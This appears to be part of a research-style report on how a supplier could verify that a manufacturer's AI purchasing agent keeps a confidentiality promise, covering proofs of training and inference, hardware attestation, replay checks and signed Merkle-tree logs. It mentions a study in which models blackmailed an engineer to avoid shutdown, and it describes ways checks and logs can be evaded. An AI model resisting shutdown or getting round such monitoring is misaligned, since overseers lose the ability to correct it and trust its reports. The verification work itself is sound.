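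*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains why proofs for larger models require so much computation and memory. AI chips are fast because they work with short, imprecise numbers of 8 or 16 bits, while many proof systems need exact arithmetic on numbers of about 256 bits. The proof must also account for every intermediate value in the calculation. For one fine-tuning step on a 7-billion-parameter model, this takes 2.9 terabytes of memory in total, which a single processor can handle only by working layer by layer.

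Researchers keep the cost down by proving only the training of an adapter. The most common kind, LoRA, leaves a table of weights W as it is and adds the product of two thin tables:

W + BA.

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. A rank-8 adapter, in which B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, holds 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many.

In *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), proving one training step on a single example took 122 seconds for a model with 3 billion parameters and 249 seconds for one with 13 billion. Preparing the cryptographic commitments, which fix the values that the proof refers to, took another 156 to 554 seconds. Xia and colleagues estimate that proving a step takes about 1,000 times as long as running the step without a proof. Proving 3,000 steps one after another would take one processor four to nine days, excluding the commitments.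 Checking a proof took under four seconds.

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) reports much lower figures of 16.8 seconds per step for adapters of rank 8 and 31.2 seconds for rank 16, on a server with two to four large processors. One pass through 200,000 examples in batches of 64 takes 3,125 steps, so the rank-8 proofs would need about 15 hours. The system then combines all the proofs into one file of about 4 megabytes, which the supplier could check itself on a laptop in a fifth of a second. The model's quality fell slightly, with its perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, rising by 2% to 3%. These figures can't be compared directly with those of Liao and colleagues, since the hardware and settings differ, and Xia and colleagues list the size of Akgül and colleagues' model as unreported.

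The certificate shows that the developer started from a particular public model, drew every batch from a dataset it had committed to in advance, and followed the declared recipe within a stated rounding error. When the researchers secretly changed the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, the proof failed immediately. The certificate can also enforce quotas, such as a 5% limit on examples from medical texts, without revealing any of the examples.

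| Method | Extra cost | Largest model tested | What can slip through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript and memorisation test (Choi and colleagues) | About 1.3% of training, plus reruns | 1 billion parameters | Small undeclared additions |
| Step records with random replay (Liu and Sharma) | Up to 19% more time | 2 billion parameters | Additions packed into a few steps |
| Zero-knowledge proof of adapter training (Liao and colleagues) | About 1,000 times the plain step | 13 billion parameters | Anything already in the base model |
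| Verifiable fine-tuning (Akgül and colleagues) | 17 to 31 seconds per step | Unreported | Anything already in the base model, and false labels on the data |

The developer labels the examples before it commits to the dataset, and the proof shows only that the number of examples with each label meets the quota, not that the labels are accurate. An example of an agent leaking a price list can therefore be labelled "general".

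*A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that zero-knowledge proofs of training hide the data and the model but not the training procedure, which is often a trade secret. Liu and Sharma's records need only a hash of the procedure. Xia and colleagues also list a kind of proof that takes less computation, which shows that a finished model reaches a claimed score on inputs an auditor picked. It took 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model, regardless of how long the model had been trained. But it is closer to a certified test result than to a disclosure, because it does not show which data produced the model.

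For clause A, verifiable fine-tuning is well suited to the case where the manufacturer trained its own adapter. The manufacturer then had both the opportunity and a motive to make the agent indiscreet, and the proof covers the part it trained. Proving the full training of a leading model this way is infeasible at a thousand times the cost.

### What the data says about conduct

Even if the supplier had a perfect certificate, it would establish only the dataset's fingerprint, and somebody would still have to read the data. The GPT-2 run used 8.8 billion tokens, or about 6.6 billion words. At 250 words a minute, one person would need 50 years without a break to read them, and GPT-2 is a very small model. The verifier would have to use software to search most of the data and read only the part meant to shape the model's character. That part can be quite short, and Anthropic's recent work suggests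 what to look for in it.

A 2025 study found that models from several companies did things like blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down when they were placed in fictional dilemmas. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that training a model on similar dilemmas with the right answers improved its scores on the test but not on separate audits of its conduct. Training the model to give good advice to people facing ethical dilemmas of their own worked better. It cut the model's misbehaviour in the fictional test to about zero, even though the advice was not about an AI under threat.

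A companion post, Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), reports that 3 million tokens of advice produced the same improvement as 84 million tokens of invented honeypots. A person could read 3 million tokens in about 150 hours. Stories about AI systems behaving well also helped, as did documents about Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave and why.

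A verifier who reads training data for signs of clause A might therefore look for the wrong thing. On these results, thousands of examples in which an agent declines to show a rival a confidential price list may be weaker evidence than a smaller set that explains why people keep confidences. The price-list examples would also spoil the supplier's leak test, since the model would have been trained on similar cases. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June*, a review of recent research, draws the same lesson from Anthropic's work: training on cases that resemble a test quietly makes the test less informative. Disclosure is useful here even if it reveals little about the promise itself, because the supplier can use it to judge how far to trust a good test score.

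The verifier would also need the data from earlier stages of training, not just the last. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained two models on documents that discussed a different statement of intended values for each model, then gave both identical training in good behaviour. The models generalised differently and adopted different values. A certificate that covers only an adapter or the final tuning would be the same for both.

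It isn't clear how often earlier documents matter this much. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model on documents about misaligned AI, between its general training and its final tuning. The model behaved worse in situations close to those in the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after training in reasoning. In more realistic tests of chat and agent work, documents describing good AI systems and documents describing bad ones did not lead to substantially different behavior. One possible explanation for the difference from Li and colleagues' results is that their later training dealt with the same values as the documents, whereas training in reasoning mostly concerns other things. Nobody has tested that directly. This is a problem for a verifier, because the same kind of document can be decisive in one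 model and irrelevant in another.

Anthropic's announcement of Claude's constitution, reposted as *Claude's new constitution*, describes training models as difficult and warns that Claude may not always live up to the document. Anthropic gives this warning even though it can see all of its own training data, so a supplier with only a summary of the data should not expect to predict the model's conduct from that summary.

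Suppose the supplier is 99% sure that the disclosed dataset is complete. After an expert has read it, the supplier estimates a 70% chance that such data would make the agent keep clause A. The probability that both hold is 0.99 × 0.70, or about 69%. A flawless cryptographic proof of completeness would raise this only to 70%, and the supplier needs 90%.

### A promise made after the training ended

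The developer finished training the model before the manufacturer and the supplier began to talk. Clause A and the cost sheet did not exist then, so the training data can't contain the promise. At most it contains material that encourages general traits, such as honesty, discretion and respect for agreements. The most a supplier can conclude from it is that the agent tends to keep confidences.

General traits are also what developers are most willing to disclose. Claude's constitution, for example, is public. On the podcast *Scaling Laws*, Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026) discuss it as a 20,000-word account of the model's values, character and ethical framework, which Anthropic uses in both supervised training, where the model learns from examples, and reinforcement learning. Without a proof of training data, the supplier has only Anthropic's word for how it used the text. This is still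 better evidence than no disclosure, because outsiders can test the model against the developer's published aims, and the developer would have to explain itself if the model turned out to have learned the opposite.

The manufacturer could put clause A into the training data after the fact by training an adapter on examples of the agent protecting this supplier's prices, and use verifiable fine-tuning to prove it had done so. The examples would have to leave out the real figures, because the adapter could memorise them and then also leak them. The proof would show the supplier only that the manufacturer had tried to make the agent comply. The results on test-like cases suggest that such an adapter might refuse a rival who asks for the price list but still paste the margins into a summary for the finance department.

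The supplier may not have thought to ask for a promise that nobody will train on the cost sheet, but training records do provide direct evidence for it. Companies often use past conversations to improve their models. If the manufacturer or the developer did this with the purchasing agent's conversations, the figures could end up in the weights of a later model and remain there after every copy of the file was deleted. With a record like that of Liu and Sharma, the supplier could run an exclusion query for each line of the sheet whenever a new model replaced the old one. Each line would have to be at least as long as the window of L tokens, and the query would miss figures that someone had rounded or moved into a different table before training.

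## Proving that the checked model is the one that acts

Tests, audits and training records all describe one set of weights. The manufacturer could pass every check with one model and connect another to its email on the day the cost sheet arrives. It could also keep the same model but add an adapter, or an instruction to share supplier prices with sister companies.

The model that acts can differ from the one that was checked without anyone being dishonest. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) mentions tests of companies that host Kimi K2, an open-weight model. By rough measures of how they called tools, some hosts' copies were only 61% to 72% similar to the reference version. A fault in Anthropic's service also went unnoticed for weeks. It stopped the model from choosing its most likely next tokens, and some replies to English questions contained Thai or Chinese characters. A leak test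 run before the fault would have poorly predicted how the agent behaved during it.

The risk mainly concerns clause A, because an order is worth the same to the supplier whether it comes from the model the supplier checked or from a substitute.

### A fingerprint of the weights

The easiest safeguard is a hash of the weights. The auditor prints it in its report, and anyone with the weight file can recompute it.

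The hash identifies the file that the auditor examined, but it doesn't show which file the manufacturer's server has loaded. If the manufacturer rents a closed model, neither it nor the supplier has a file to hash. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) proposes certificates that tie an agent to its model and tools but identify the model only by provider, name and version. The certificate would stay valid if the provider changed the weights without changing the name. The supplier therefore needs something that connects the hash to the computation behind each email.

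### Remote attestation

A trusted execution environment is an isolated part of a processor that runs a program while preventing the machine's owner from reading or altering it. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, describe what such a trusted computer can give its user: a certificate that a particular output came from running a particular program on a particular input. In remote attestation, the hardware signs a statement about the software and model it is running. For the purchasing agent, the exchange would go like this:

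1. The supplier sends a new random number, so that the manufacturer can't answer with an old statement.
2. The hardware hashes the software it loads. That software then hashes the weight file, and anything else the supplier has asked about, before using it. These hashes are the measurements.
3. The chip signs the measurements and the random number with a secret key. The chip's maker vouches for the key with a certificate.
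4. The supplier checks the certificate, the signature and the random number, and compares each measurement with the hash in the audit report.

If everything matches, the supplier can encrypt the cost sheet so that only the attested software can open it. This is an advantage for clause A, since proofs and replays can identify a model but can't keep the sheet away from other programs. The supplier still has to know what the measured software does, because a program that loads the right weights and then copies every document to a shared folder would also produce a valid attestation.

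Attestation takes little computation, because the machine runs the model once and signs a short message. It works for models of any size the hardware supports. *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, an August 2026 review of the options by the company noze, describes attestation as available now. But according to Zhou, most commercial language-model services lack the necessary hardware set-up.

The supplier also has to trust the chip's maker. Song (2026) objects in *FlashProve-Next* that attestation depends on the maker's root keys, its firmware and the chip's resistance to side channels, which are indirect leaks through effects such as timing or power use. Song adds that attestation works only on certain graphics processors, and not on Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. For the H100, noze notes, Nvidia's own list of protections excludes sophisticated physical attacks. That exclusion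 is serious if the agent runs on the manufacturer's premises, because the manufacturer has both a reason to cheat and physical access to the chip. A machine in a third party's data centre is safer for the supplier, because the manufacturer would need the data centre's help to carry out such an attack.

### Proofs of inference

A proof of inference does not require trusting the hardware. The model's operator publishes a cryptographic commitment to its weights, then attaches to each reply a certificate that the committed model produced it. This applies the same method as zero-knowledge proofs of training to a single use of the finished model. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents it as a way to detect whether a routing service has secretly switched models or an attacker has altered the reply on its way to the user.

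Until recently, such proofs were impractically slow. Karvonen and colleagues repeat an estimate that zkLLM, a 2024 system, would need about 18 days to prove a 2,000-token reply from a 13-billion-parameter model, plus 23 days to prepare the commitments. In November 2026, Solberg reported in *Sable* a 90-second proof of a 4,096-token sequence from a model more than twice as large.

| System | Largest model | Proving speed on one graphics processor | Hides the weights? | Figures from |
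|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | 803 seconds per pass through the model | Yes | Karvonen and colleagues |
| Sable | 32 billion | About 44 tokens a second | No | Solberg |
| FlashProve (Anthropic) | 401 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion | About 111 tokens a second | Yes | Solberg |
| FlashProve-Next | 0.6 billion, with partial tests up to 30 billion | 450 seconds per proof | By design, but the security argument is unfinished | Song |

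The supplier could afford this. Solberg prices a 4,096-token proof at 6.4 cents. A proof for 16,384 tokens takes 398 seconds, which at the same rate costs about 28 cents. If the agent has 2,000 relevant conversations of that length in the 90 days, proving them all would cost about $550, while 57,000 short test conversations would cost about $6,800. Generating a proof is still 41 to 50 times slower than computing the same tokens.

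Sable and FlashProve both produce proofs about a modified version of the model. Computers round when they add fractions, so the order of the additions can slightly change the total, which can change the model's next word. To get one definite answer, these systems replace the fractions with whole numbers. Sable's version of its 32-billion-parameter model picks the same most likely token as the original at 86.3% of positions. If the auditor tested the original, the supplier has a valid proof about a model that nobody checked for leaks. The auditor must therefore test the whole-number version, and the manufacturer must use that version in its business.

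Sable's proofs also reveal some of the computation. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would be enough to leak a closed model's weights, so Sable suits open models. FlashProve hides the weights, but Solberg, whose system competes with it, points out that by default it checks only one token of a reply. An optional setting checks every token by a looser standard. Neither setting checks the random sampling that most services use to choose words, and a reply that someone has cut short passes as a complete, shorter reply.

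Song instead leaves the ordinary service unchanged. The system records the computation and proves randomly chosen pieces of it, much as Liu and Sharma replay randomly chosen training steps. By default, it guarantees detection only when at least half the computation is bad or at least half the tokens break the sampling rule. This is reasonable against the cheating Song had in mind, where a provider saves money by running a cheaper model. It is nearly useless against a manufacturer that wants to extract one number from the cost sheet, because "43.17 euros" is a few tokens in a long email. Lowering both thresholds to 10% raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and the proving work by a factor of 6.6, and the price of a bearing would still leak undetected.

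Faster checks sample even less of the computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a protocol that commits to the whole computation in 5.8 milliseconds and then opens only a path through the network, which a verifier can check in 12 milliseconds. On the same 7-billion-parameter model, zkLLM needed 388 seconds. A check this fast could be worthwhile against wholesale substitution of the model, but it has the same trouble with small changes.

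### Replaying a logged request

A verifier with access to the model can repeat a logged request and compare the replies. Simple repetition is unreliable because rounding differences can change the reply even when the model is the same. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which the same prompt produced 80 different replies in 1,000 runs, even though the software always chose the most likely token.

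Their method, Token-DiFR, removes most of this variation by sharing the random seed. The model gives each possible next token i a score ℓᵢ. The sampling software draws a random number gᵢ from the seed and picks the token with the largest value of

ℓᵢ + T·gᵢ,

where T is the temperature, a setting that controls how varied the replies are. A verifier with the same seed can calculate which token should have won. More than 98% of tokens match exactly, and where they differ there are usually only two or three candidates. In 300 tokens, the method could almost perfectly distinguish a model from a copy with its weights compressed to 4 bits. The check adds nothing to the cost of producing the reply. The verifier can also process the finished text in one pass, which often handles three to five times as many tokens per second as writing it.

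Zhou extends replay into a full scheme for agents. Each agent's certificate states how reproducible its replies are. A log keeps a hash of every input, signed by both sender and receiver, so that the agent can't later substitute a more innocent input. To check a reply, the verifier obtains the original input, confirms that it matches the hash, runs the declared model on it and compares the output with the reply. If the agent is certified as fully reproducible, the two texts must match exactly. For other agents, the verifier counts the positions at which both texts have the same character, divides by the length of the longer text, and requires a minimum score.

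According to Zhou, a different model passes this check by coincidence on at most about 2% of prompts. Its chance of passing on all n independent prompts would then be at most about 0.02ⁿ, or about 1 in 300 million for five prompts.

That figure looks too good in light of Zhou's own experiment with nine models from seven providers. Let q be the share of replies from a different model that pass, and f the share of honest replies that fail. Zhou measures the quality of a threshold by

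J = 1 − f − q,

which would be 1 for a perfect test. The best threshold for character matching had a J of 0.572, so f and q add up to at least 43% at any threshold. If q is 2%, honest replies fail at least 41% of the time, and an honest model has only about a 7% chance of passing five prompts in a row. Replay can still work if the verifier counts passes instead of demanding a perfect record. Out of 20 prompts, an honest model would pass about 12 and a substitute usually none or one.

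These averages cover models with very different scores. Repeated replies from Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 0.987, while those from Kimi K2.5 averaged 0.169, not far above the 0.114 for replies from different models. The supplier should ask for the figure for the manufacturer's model before paying for replays.

Zhou fine-tuned hidden triggers into three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, and replaying ten prompts exposed the change about 99% of the time. The verifier didn't have to find the trigger, because the training had also altered the models' replies to ordinary prompts. This is encouraging for a supplier worried about a secret adapter, though Zhou leaves open whether subtler training would escape detection.

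A clean set of replays has the same statistical limits as a clean leak test. After 50 matching replies, Zhou's bound gives 99% confidence only that the running model differs from the declared one on at most 8.9% of prompts. If every differing reply might contain a leak, lowering that limit to the 5.3 in 100,000 that clause A requires would take about 87,000 matching replays.

Access is the larger obstacle. The verifier needs the model, the full text of the conversation and the seed, and Song notes that customers of a closed service never have all three. As with an audit of real use, the developer or a trusted auditor would have to run the replays, not the supplier. The contract would also have to secure what Zhou calls "negotiated replay rights".

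Some replay methods compare compact fingerprints of the model's activations instead of the words. Karvonen and colleagues warn that these fingerprints show only that the model could have processed the text, not that it wrote it. An employee could type an email containing the supplier's prices, run it through the approved model and obtain a valid fingerprint.

### Testing an API from outside

Without a log or a seed, a verifier can study only the text the service returns. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, describes one of the newest such tests. The tester sends 200 requests to a service and uses a local copy of the advertised model to measure how improbable each reply is. After adjusting for temperature, which affects all the replies together, the tester counts those that are still very improbable. An audit costs less than 16 cents in fees and takes two to eight minutes on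 a graphics processor.

The test's success depends heavily on the substitute model. When a service advertised Qwen3.8-27B, used ordinary settings and secretly sent 10% of requests to a DeepSeek model, the test detected the substitution every time. When the substitute was the previous Qwen release, hosted on the developer's own platform, the test never detected it if 10% of requests were diverted, and did so in only 7% of audits if 25% were. The false alarm rate was below 7% for each of the 26 honest services.

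Outside tests have further weaknesses. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that a dishonest provider may recognise specially constructed test queries and send them to the real model. Scores on standard benchmarks are even weaker evidence. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that compressed models can score about as well as the originals, and that an undisclosed temperature can make an honest service look suspicious.

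The worst problem for clause A is that *API-TAIL* deliberately treats a default system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation, as legitimate variation. That makes sense for a customer who wants the right model, but the supplier would get a clean result even if those instructions included passing on the supplier's prices.

### What else the check has to cover

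Since clause A binds the whole promising system, identifying the weights is only part of the check.

| Part | A change that could break clause A | What the supplier can ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | A new line allows price comparisons for sister companies | A hash of the full text, among the attested measurements |
| Tools | The email tool starts copying messages to a shared folder | A hash of each tool's code and permissions |
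| Memory | Someone deletes the note of clause A or changes its end date | A separate, unchangeable file for the clause, with its own hash |
| Sampling settings | A higher temperature makes unusual replies more common | Fixed settings and a seed that the manufacturer doesn't choose |
| Surrounding software | A new compaction rule drops the clause from long conversations | A hash of the software, among the attested measurements |

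None of the published schemes covers everything in the table. Zhou's certificate includes a hash of the agent's tools, their versions and their permissions, and the agent loses its access if any of these change. For a closed tool, though, the hash covers only the public description, so the code could change unnoticed. Zhou also leaves out memory because it changes all the time, so the manufacturer could delete the note of clause A and the certificate would remain valid. Song's commitment includes hidden instructions and the sampling rule, but it doesn't guarantee that information returned by outside tools is true.

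The seed matters because the manufacturer can run the agent as often as it likes. Suppose the agent leaks in 1 of 200 tempting conversations. If the manufacturer repeated one such conversation with new seeds, it would get a leak after about 200 attempts on average. Each attempt would be a genuine run of the approved model. Sable derives its seed partly from a number that the client supplies. For clause A, that number would have to come from the supplier or its auditor, since the manufacturer may be the client.

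The manufacturer also decides which runs to prove. It could supply 2,000 valid proofs and still show the sheet to a second, unapproved agent. Encrypting the sheet so that only the attested system can read it prevents this, as long as the sheet's contents stay inside that system. If the purchasing agent sends a summary to the finance department's agent, the finance agent needs its own check. Zhou proves a similar result for replay, where one unverifiable agent in a chain undermines the verification of everything after it.

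### When the model changes within the 90 days

An attestation from day 1 is no evidence about the software running on day 40. The supplier should therefore be able to request a new one at any time, and should get one automatically whenever the system restarts. A new attestation will show if the weights have changed, but it won't show whether the new model keeps secrets. A commitment held in the weights must therefore be tested again whenever the weights change.

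Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Governed Individuation* that an agent identity based on a hash of the weights "cannot survive the first field update". They instead hash the agent's mandate, its prohibitions and the limits of its authority, and let the weights, memory and tools change freely. Software outside the model blocks actions beyond those limits, and only the operator's signature can widen the limits. A written prohibition on sharing the sheet could then outlast a change of model. The supplier would also want the right to countersign any widening of the limits, because it is worried about the operator.

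For a weight-held commitment, the simplest solution is to freeze the model. A manufacturer that runs an open-weight model can keep the same file for 90 days, and the contract can state its hash. A manufacturer that rents a model depends on the developer. Anthropic's minimum of 60 days' notice before retirement doesn't cover the full term of clause A, so the manufacturer would need a separate promise of availability until day 90, or a plan for the last month. The contract could include these terms:

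- The manufacturer uses one exact version of the model, not a name that automatically points to the latest release. If it rents the model, it obtains the developer's undertaking not to change the weights or their numerical precision under that version.
- It forwards any retirement notice within two working days. With 60 days' notice from the developer, this leaves about eight weeks to test a successor.
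- It gives ten working days' notice of planned changes to instructions, tools or sampling settings.
- No new version of the system receives the sheet until the supplier has accepted it. If the old model retires first, the manufacturer deletes its copies of the sheet.
- If an urgent security fix can't wait, the manufacturer removes the agent's access to the sheet before installing it.
- The manufacturer pays for any new tests that its changes make necessary.

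The notice periods are examples. The supplier should base them on how long its own tests take. Ten days' notice is of little use if its auditor needs three weeks. For clause B, the freeze can end as soon as the agent has placed the order.

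## Signed records of the promise

Freezing the model preserves its habits, but clause A is text in a memory that the manufacturer controls. An employee or the agent could change "90 days" to "30 days" in week five, and the edited note would show no sign of the change. A signed record is an entry with a digital signature that makes any later change detectable. An append-only log extends this protection to a list of entries, because removing or altering an old entry leaves a mismatch that a verifier can find. Both techniques are inexpensive and decades old. A verifier can use them to establish what the promise said, but they give much weaker evidence about what happened to it afterwards.

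### Writing clause A as a record

The record has to be precise enough for a stranger to decide whether somebody has broken the promise. A version for clause A might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Debtor | The manufacturer, identified by its company registration number |
| Agent | The purchasing agent's public key and a hash of its approved configuration |
| Creditor | The supplier and its public key |
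| Subject | A hash of the cost sheet joined to a random number |
| Duty | Reveal no figure from the sheet, exact or approximate, to any person or system except the purchasing agent |
| Start and end | 1 April 2027, 00:00 UTC, to 30 June 2027, 00:00 UTC |
| Release | Only by a later record signed with the supplier's key |
| Authority | A hash of the document that allows the agent to accept such terms |

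The hash identifies the cost sheet without revealing it. The random number prevents a competitor who knows every line but one from finding the last by testing guesses. A computer can hash all 100,000 possible prices below 1,000 euros in a moment.

Two programs can also store the same fields in different orders, which would give the same promise two different hashes. *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026), a design for protecting agent memory, therefore converts every entry to one fixed encoding before signing it. The supplier and the manufacturer have to agree on such an encoding too.

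### Signing and timestamping

Each party has a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key, which anyone may have. If m is the encoded record, the signature is

σ = Sign(private key, m),

and anyone can run the check

Verify(public key, m, σ).

The check fails if even one character of the message m has changed, and nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature σ without the private key. Ouyang and Hou found that, on a single processor core, signing an entry took 27.5 microseconds and verifying it took 80.8.

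Both parties should sign the record, as in Zhou's log of agent interactions. The manufacturer's signature holds it to the full 90 days, and the supplier's signature prevents the supplier from later claiming that the term was a year.

A signature doesn't establish when somebody made it, because the signer can write any date in the record. To fix this, either party can send a hash of the signed record to a timestamp authority, an outside service that returns a signed statement containing the hash and the current time. The authority never sees the contract. *Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026), a proposal for controlling what agents may do, notes that "qualified" timestamps from approved European providers carry a legal presumption of integrity in EU member states.

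The timestamp proves that the signed record existed by the stated time. If a thief steals the supplier's key in May, the thief can sign a false release and date it 2 April, but cannot get an April timestamp like the one on the genuine record of clause A.

### From a chain to a tree

The next step is to put the record in a log. The simplest tamper-evident log is a hash chain. Let rᵢ be the i-th entry and H a hash function. Each link is

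hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ∥ rᵢ),

where ∥ means joining end to end. Changing an old entry changes its link and every link after it. A supplier that kept yesterday's last link can therefore tell whether anyone has since rewritten the entries before it.

No later entry protects the newest one. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tampered with a 10,000-event log at ten positions. The chain alone exposed edits and deletions at nine positions but missed them at the tenth, the final event. Clause A could well be the final event in the log on the evening the parties sign it.

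A chain is also slow to check. To connect clause A to the latest link, the verifier needs data for every entry in between. Even at one 32-byte hash per entry, that could be 2.56 gigabytes in a log of 80 million entries.

A Merkle tree shortens the check by hashing entries in pairs, then hashing the pairs together, and so on until a single hash, the root, is left. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling (2021), in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, give the standard construction for the public logs that record website certificates. An entry d becomes a leaf

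L = H(0 ∥ d),

and two neighbouring hashes a and b combine into

N = H(1 ∥ a ∥ b).

The leading 0 and 1 stop anyone from passing off a combined hash as an entry. The log's operator signs the root.

Suppose clause A is the third of eight entries. Write L₄ for the fourth leaf, N₁₂ for the combination of the first two, and N₅₋₈ for the combination of the last four. An inclusion proof consists of these three hashes. The supplier hashes its own copy of clause A to get L₃ and then calculates

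N₃₄ = H(1 ∥ L₃ ∥ L₄),

N₁₋₄ = H(1 ∥ N₁₂ ∥ N₃₄),

root = H(1 ∥ N₁₋₄ ∥ N₅₋₈).

If the result matches the signed root, clause A is in the log, word for word.

Doubling the size of the log adds only one hash to an inclusion proof. For a log of 80 million events, the proof needs 27 hashes, because 80 million lies between 2²⁶ (about 67 million) and 2²⁷ (about 134 million). At 32 bytes per hash, that is 864 bytes. A working system may need somewhat more. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) cites an earlier design by Crosby and Wallach that needed 3 kilobytes for the same number of events.

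A consistency proof shows that an older version of the log is the beginning of the newer one. If the log had four entries when the supplier first saw it, the supplier holds the old root, N₁₋₄. Once the log has eight entries, the proof is the single hash N₅₋₈. The supplier calculates H(1 ∥ N₁₋₄ ∥ N₅₋₈) and compares it with the new root. If anyone had altered clause A in the meantime, the two would not match. A proof for a log of n entries contains at most ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 1 hashes. For 80 million entries, that is 28 hashes, or 896 bytes.

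When all the checks succeed, the supplier knows that somebody signed these words with this key before this time, and that the logged words have not changed since. Each part of that conclusion rests on its own assumption:

| Evidence | What it proves | What the supplier must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | Someone with access to the private key signed these exact words | That nobody else had the key |
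| Timestamp | The signed record existed by the stated time | The timestamp authority |
| Inclusion proof | The record is in the log that has this root | That other parties have the same root |
| Consistency proof | Nobody has altered or removed entries since an earlier root | The supplier's own copy of the earlier root |

The supplier still doesn't know who controlled the key, whether the signer had authority, whether the log contains every relevant event, whether the manufacturer shows other people a different log, or whether the model ever read the record. Several designs published in 2026 are meant to solve one or more of these problems.

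### Who held the key

The purchasing agent's key might be in a file that any engineer at the manufacturer can copy. *InterSAGE* (2026), a protocol for agents from different organisations, keeps the key inside a protected program. The agent's own code can request a signature but cannot read the key, and a certificate links the key to a shared registry. The agent's side can then deny a signed action only by claiming that somebody broke into the protected program.

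This stops the agent's code from leaking the key, but it doesn't prove that the model chose the words. An employee who can submit text through the agent's application may be able to get it signed, and the machine's administrator may be able to replace the application. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026), which describes a system for preserving evidence of agent runs, concedes that the holder of a signing key can sign a false record that no later check will detect.

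How much it matters who used the signing key depends on what the record is for. A signed promise is evidence against the manufacturer. If the manufacturer has agreed to honour everything signed with that key, the supplier has little reason to care whether a model or an employee used it. A signed entry reading "sheet opened only by the purchasing agent" helps the manufacturer, which also controls the key, so the signature adds little to the manufacturer's word. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a 2026 framework for agents working across organisations, makes a similar distinction. Under its controls, each participant signs the record of what its own agents did, which commits the participant to the record's accuracy but doesn't prove that the actions happened.

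The supplier must also make sure it has the right public key. Ouyang and Hou changed their registry because an only partly trusted host could otherwise attach a registered identity to an attacker's key and then present old entries as the attacker's. The supplier can avoid depending on the manufacturer's registry by storing the public key with its own copy of clause A.

### Whether the signer had authority

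A genuine agent with a secure key may still have had no right to promise anything. Racioppi's answer is the signed mandate, modelled on the contract of mandate in Italian civil law, by which one party authorises another to act for it. A mandate is a list of eight items,

M = (id, P, A, Σ, Γ, V, D, σ_P).

The id is a unique number, P is the principal who gives the authority, and A is the agent. Σ lists the tools the agent may use and the limits on each, and Γ sets conditions, such as office hours. V is the validity period, D sets whether the agent may pass authority to other agents, and σ_P is the principal's signature on all the other fields.

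The manufacturer could give its purchasing agent a mandate to use a contract-signing tool for confidentiality terms of up to 90 days and orders of up to 1,000 units. The mandate also determines whether a permitted action goes ahead at once or waits for a person to confirm it. Any action the mandate does not grant is refused by default, and no language model takes part in the decision. If the agent delegates, the second mandate can only narrow the first.

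The principal can ratify an action that the system blocked or held, which adds a new entry and leaves the old one in place. The principal can also revoke a mandate with another signed record, so the supplier should check the mandate's signature and get timestamped confirmation that the mandate was still in force when the agent signed clause A.

Mandato is still being built. Racioppi aims to keep the delay to at most 5% of a tool's typical running time in 95% of automatic decisions, but reports no measurements. Racioppi also calls the legal interpretation of these mandates unsettled. For now, an ordinary letter from a director of the manufacturer, confirming that the firm is bound by what its agent signs, may be more useful in court, but the supplier's software can check the digital version before every deal.

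### What the log leaves out

An inclusion proof can show that an event is in the log, but an event missing from the log may still have happened. This is a serious limitation for clause A, where the supplier mainly wants to know that nothing leaked.

Agent Flight Recorder records each action in unusual detail. An entry links what the model proposed, which rules the software checked, who approved the action, what ran and what changed. It also lists the documents the agent had consulted, the versions of its code, and any other agent that had requested the work. But Bindschaedler and colleagues exclude completeness from their goals. The recorder groups events into batches and chains the batches together, so a missing batch leaves a visible gap. If an action bypasses the recorder, however, or someone suppresses it before the batch closes, the log will still appear intact.

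Seyedkazemi Ardebili measured how much a recorder can miss even without deliberate deception. In ten test scenarios, a recorder called NovaFabric logged every expected call to a model and to tools connected through a common protocol. But it captured only about 65% of the kinds of evidence the scenarios were supposed to produce, mainly because it did not yet record some categories of event.

*Right to History* puts the recorder deeper, in a trusted program through which agents on a computer submit their actions. Zhang argues that the log will contain every action within the agent's permissions and resource budget. In tests, the log recorded all 15 permitted actions and none of the five forbidden ones. Leaving out refused actions is a weakness for clause A. If an agent tried 50 times to write to a forbidden folder, the log would show none of those attempts under the default settings, although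 they would be a good reason to take the cost sheet away from the agent. Racioppi's design logs refusals as well as permissions.

Zhang also accepts that the trusted program records only what agents report. An agent runs a command itself and then submits the result, and the program checks the format of that report but not whether it is true.

The contract can at least specify what the log should contain, and *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) suggests how. The parties first choose a rule that determines which actions must be logged. For each of these actions, the log must tie together the agent's identity, the inputs and outputs, and the action's place in the sequence, so that nobody can later deny or change any of them unnoticed. For clause A, the rule could cover every message, file write and tool call by a system that has opened the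 cost sheet. If an email containing the price of a bearing is then found with no matching entry, the missing entry is itself a breach, whatever caused the leak.

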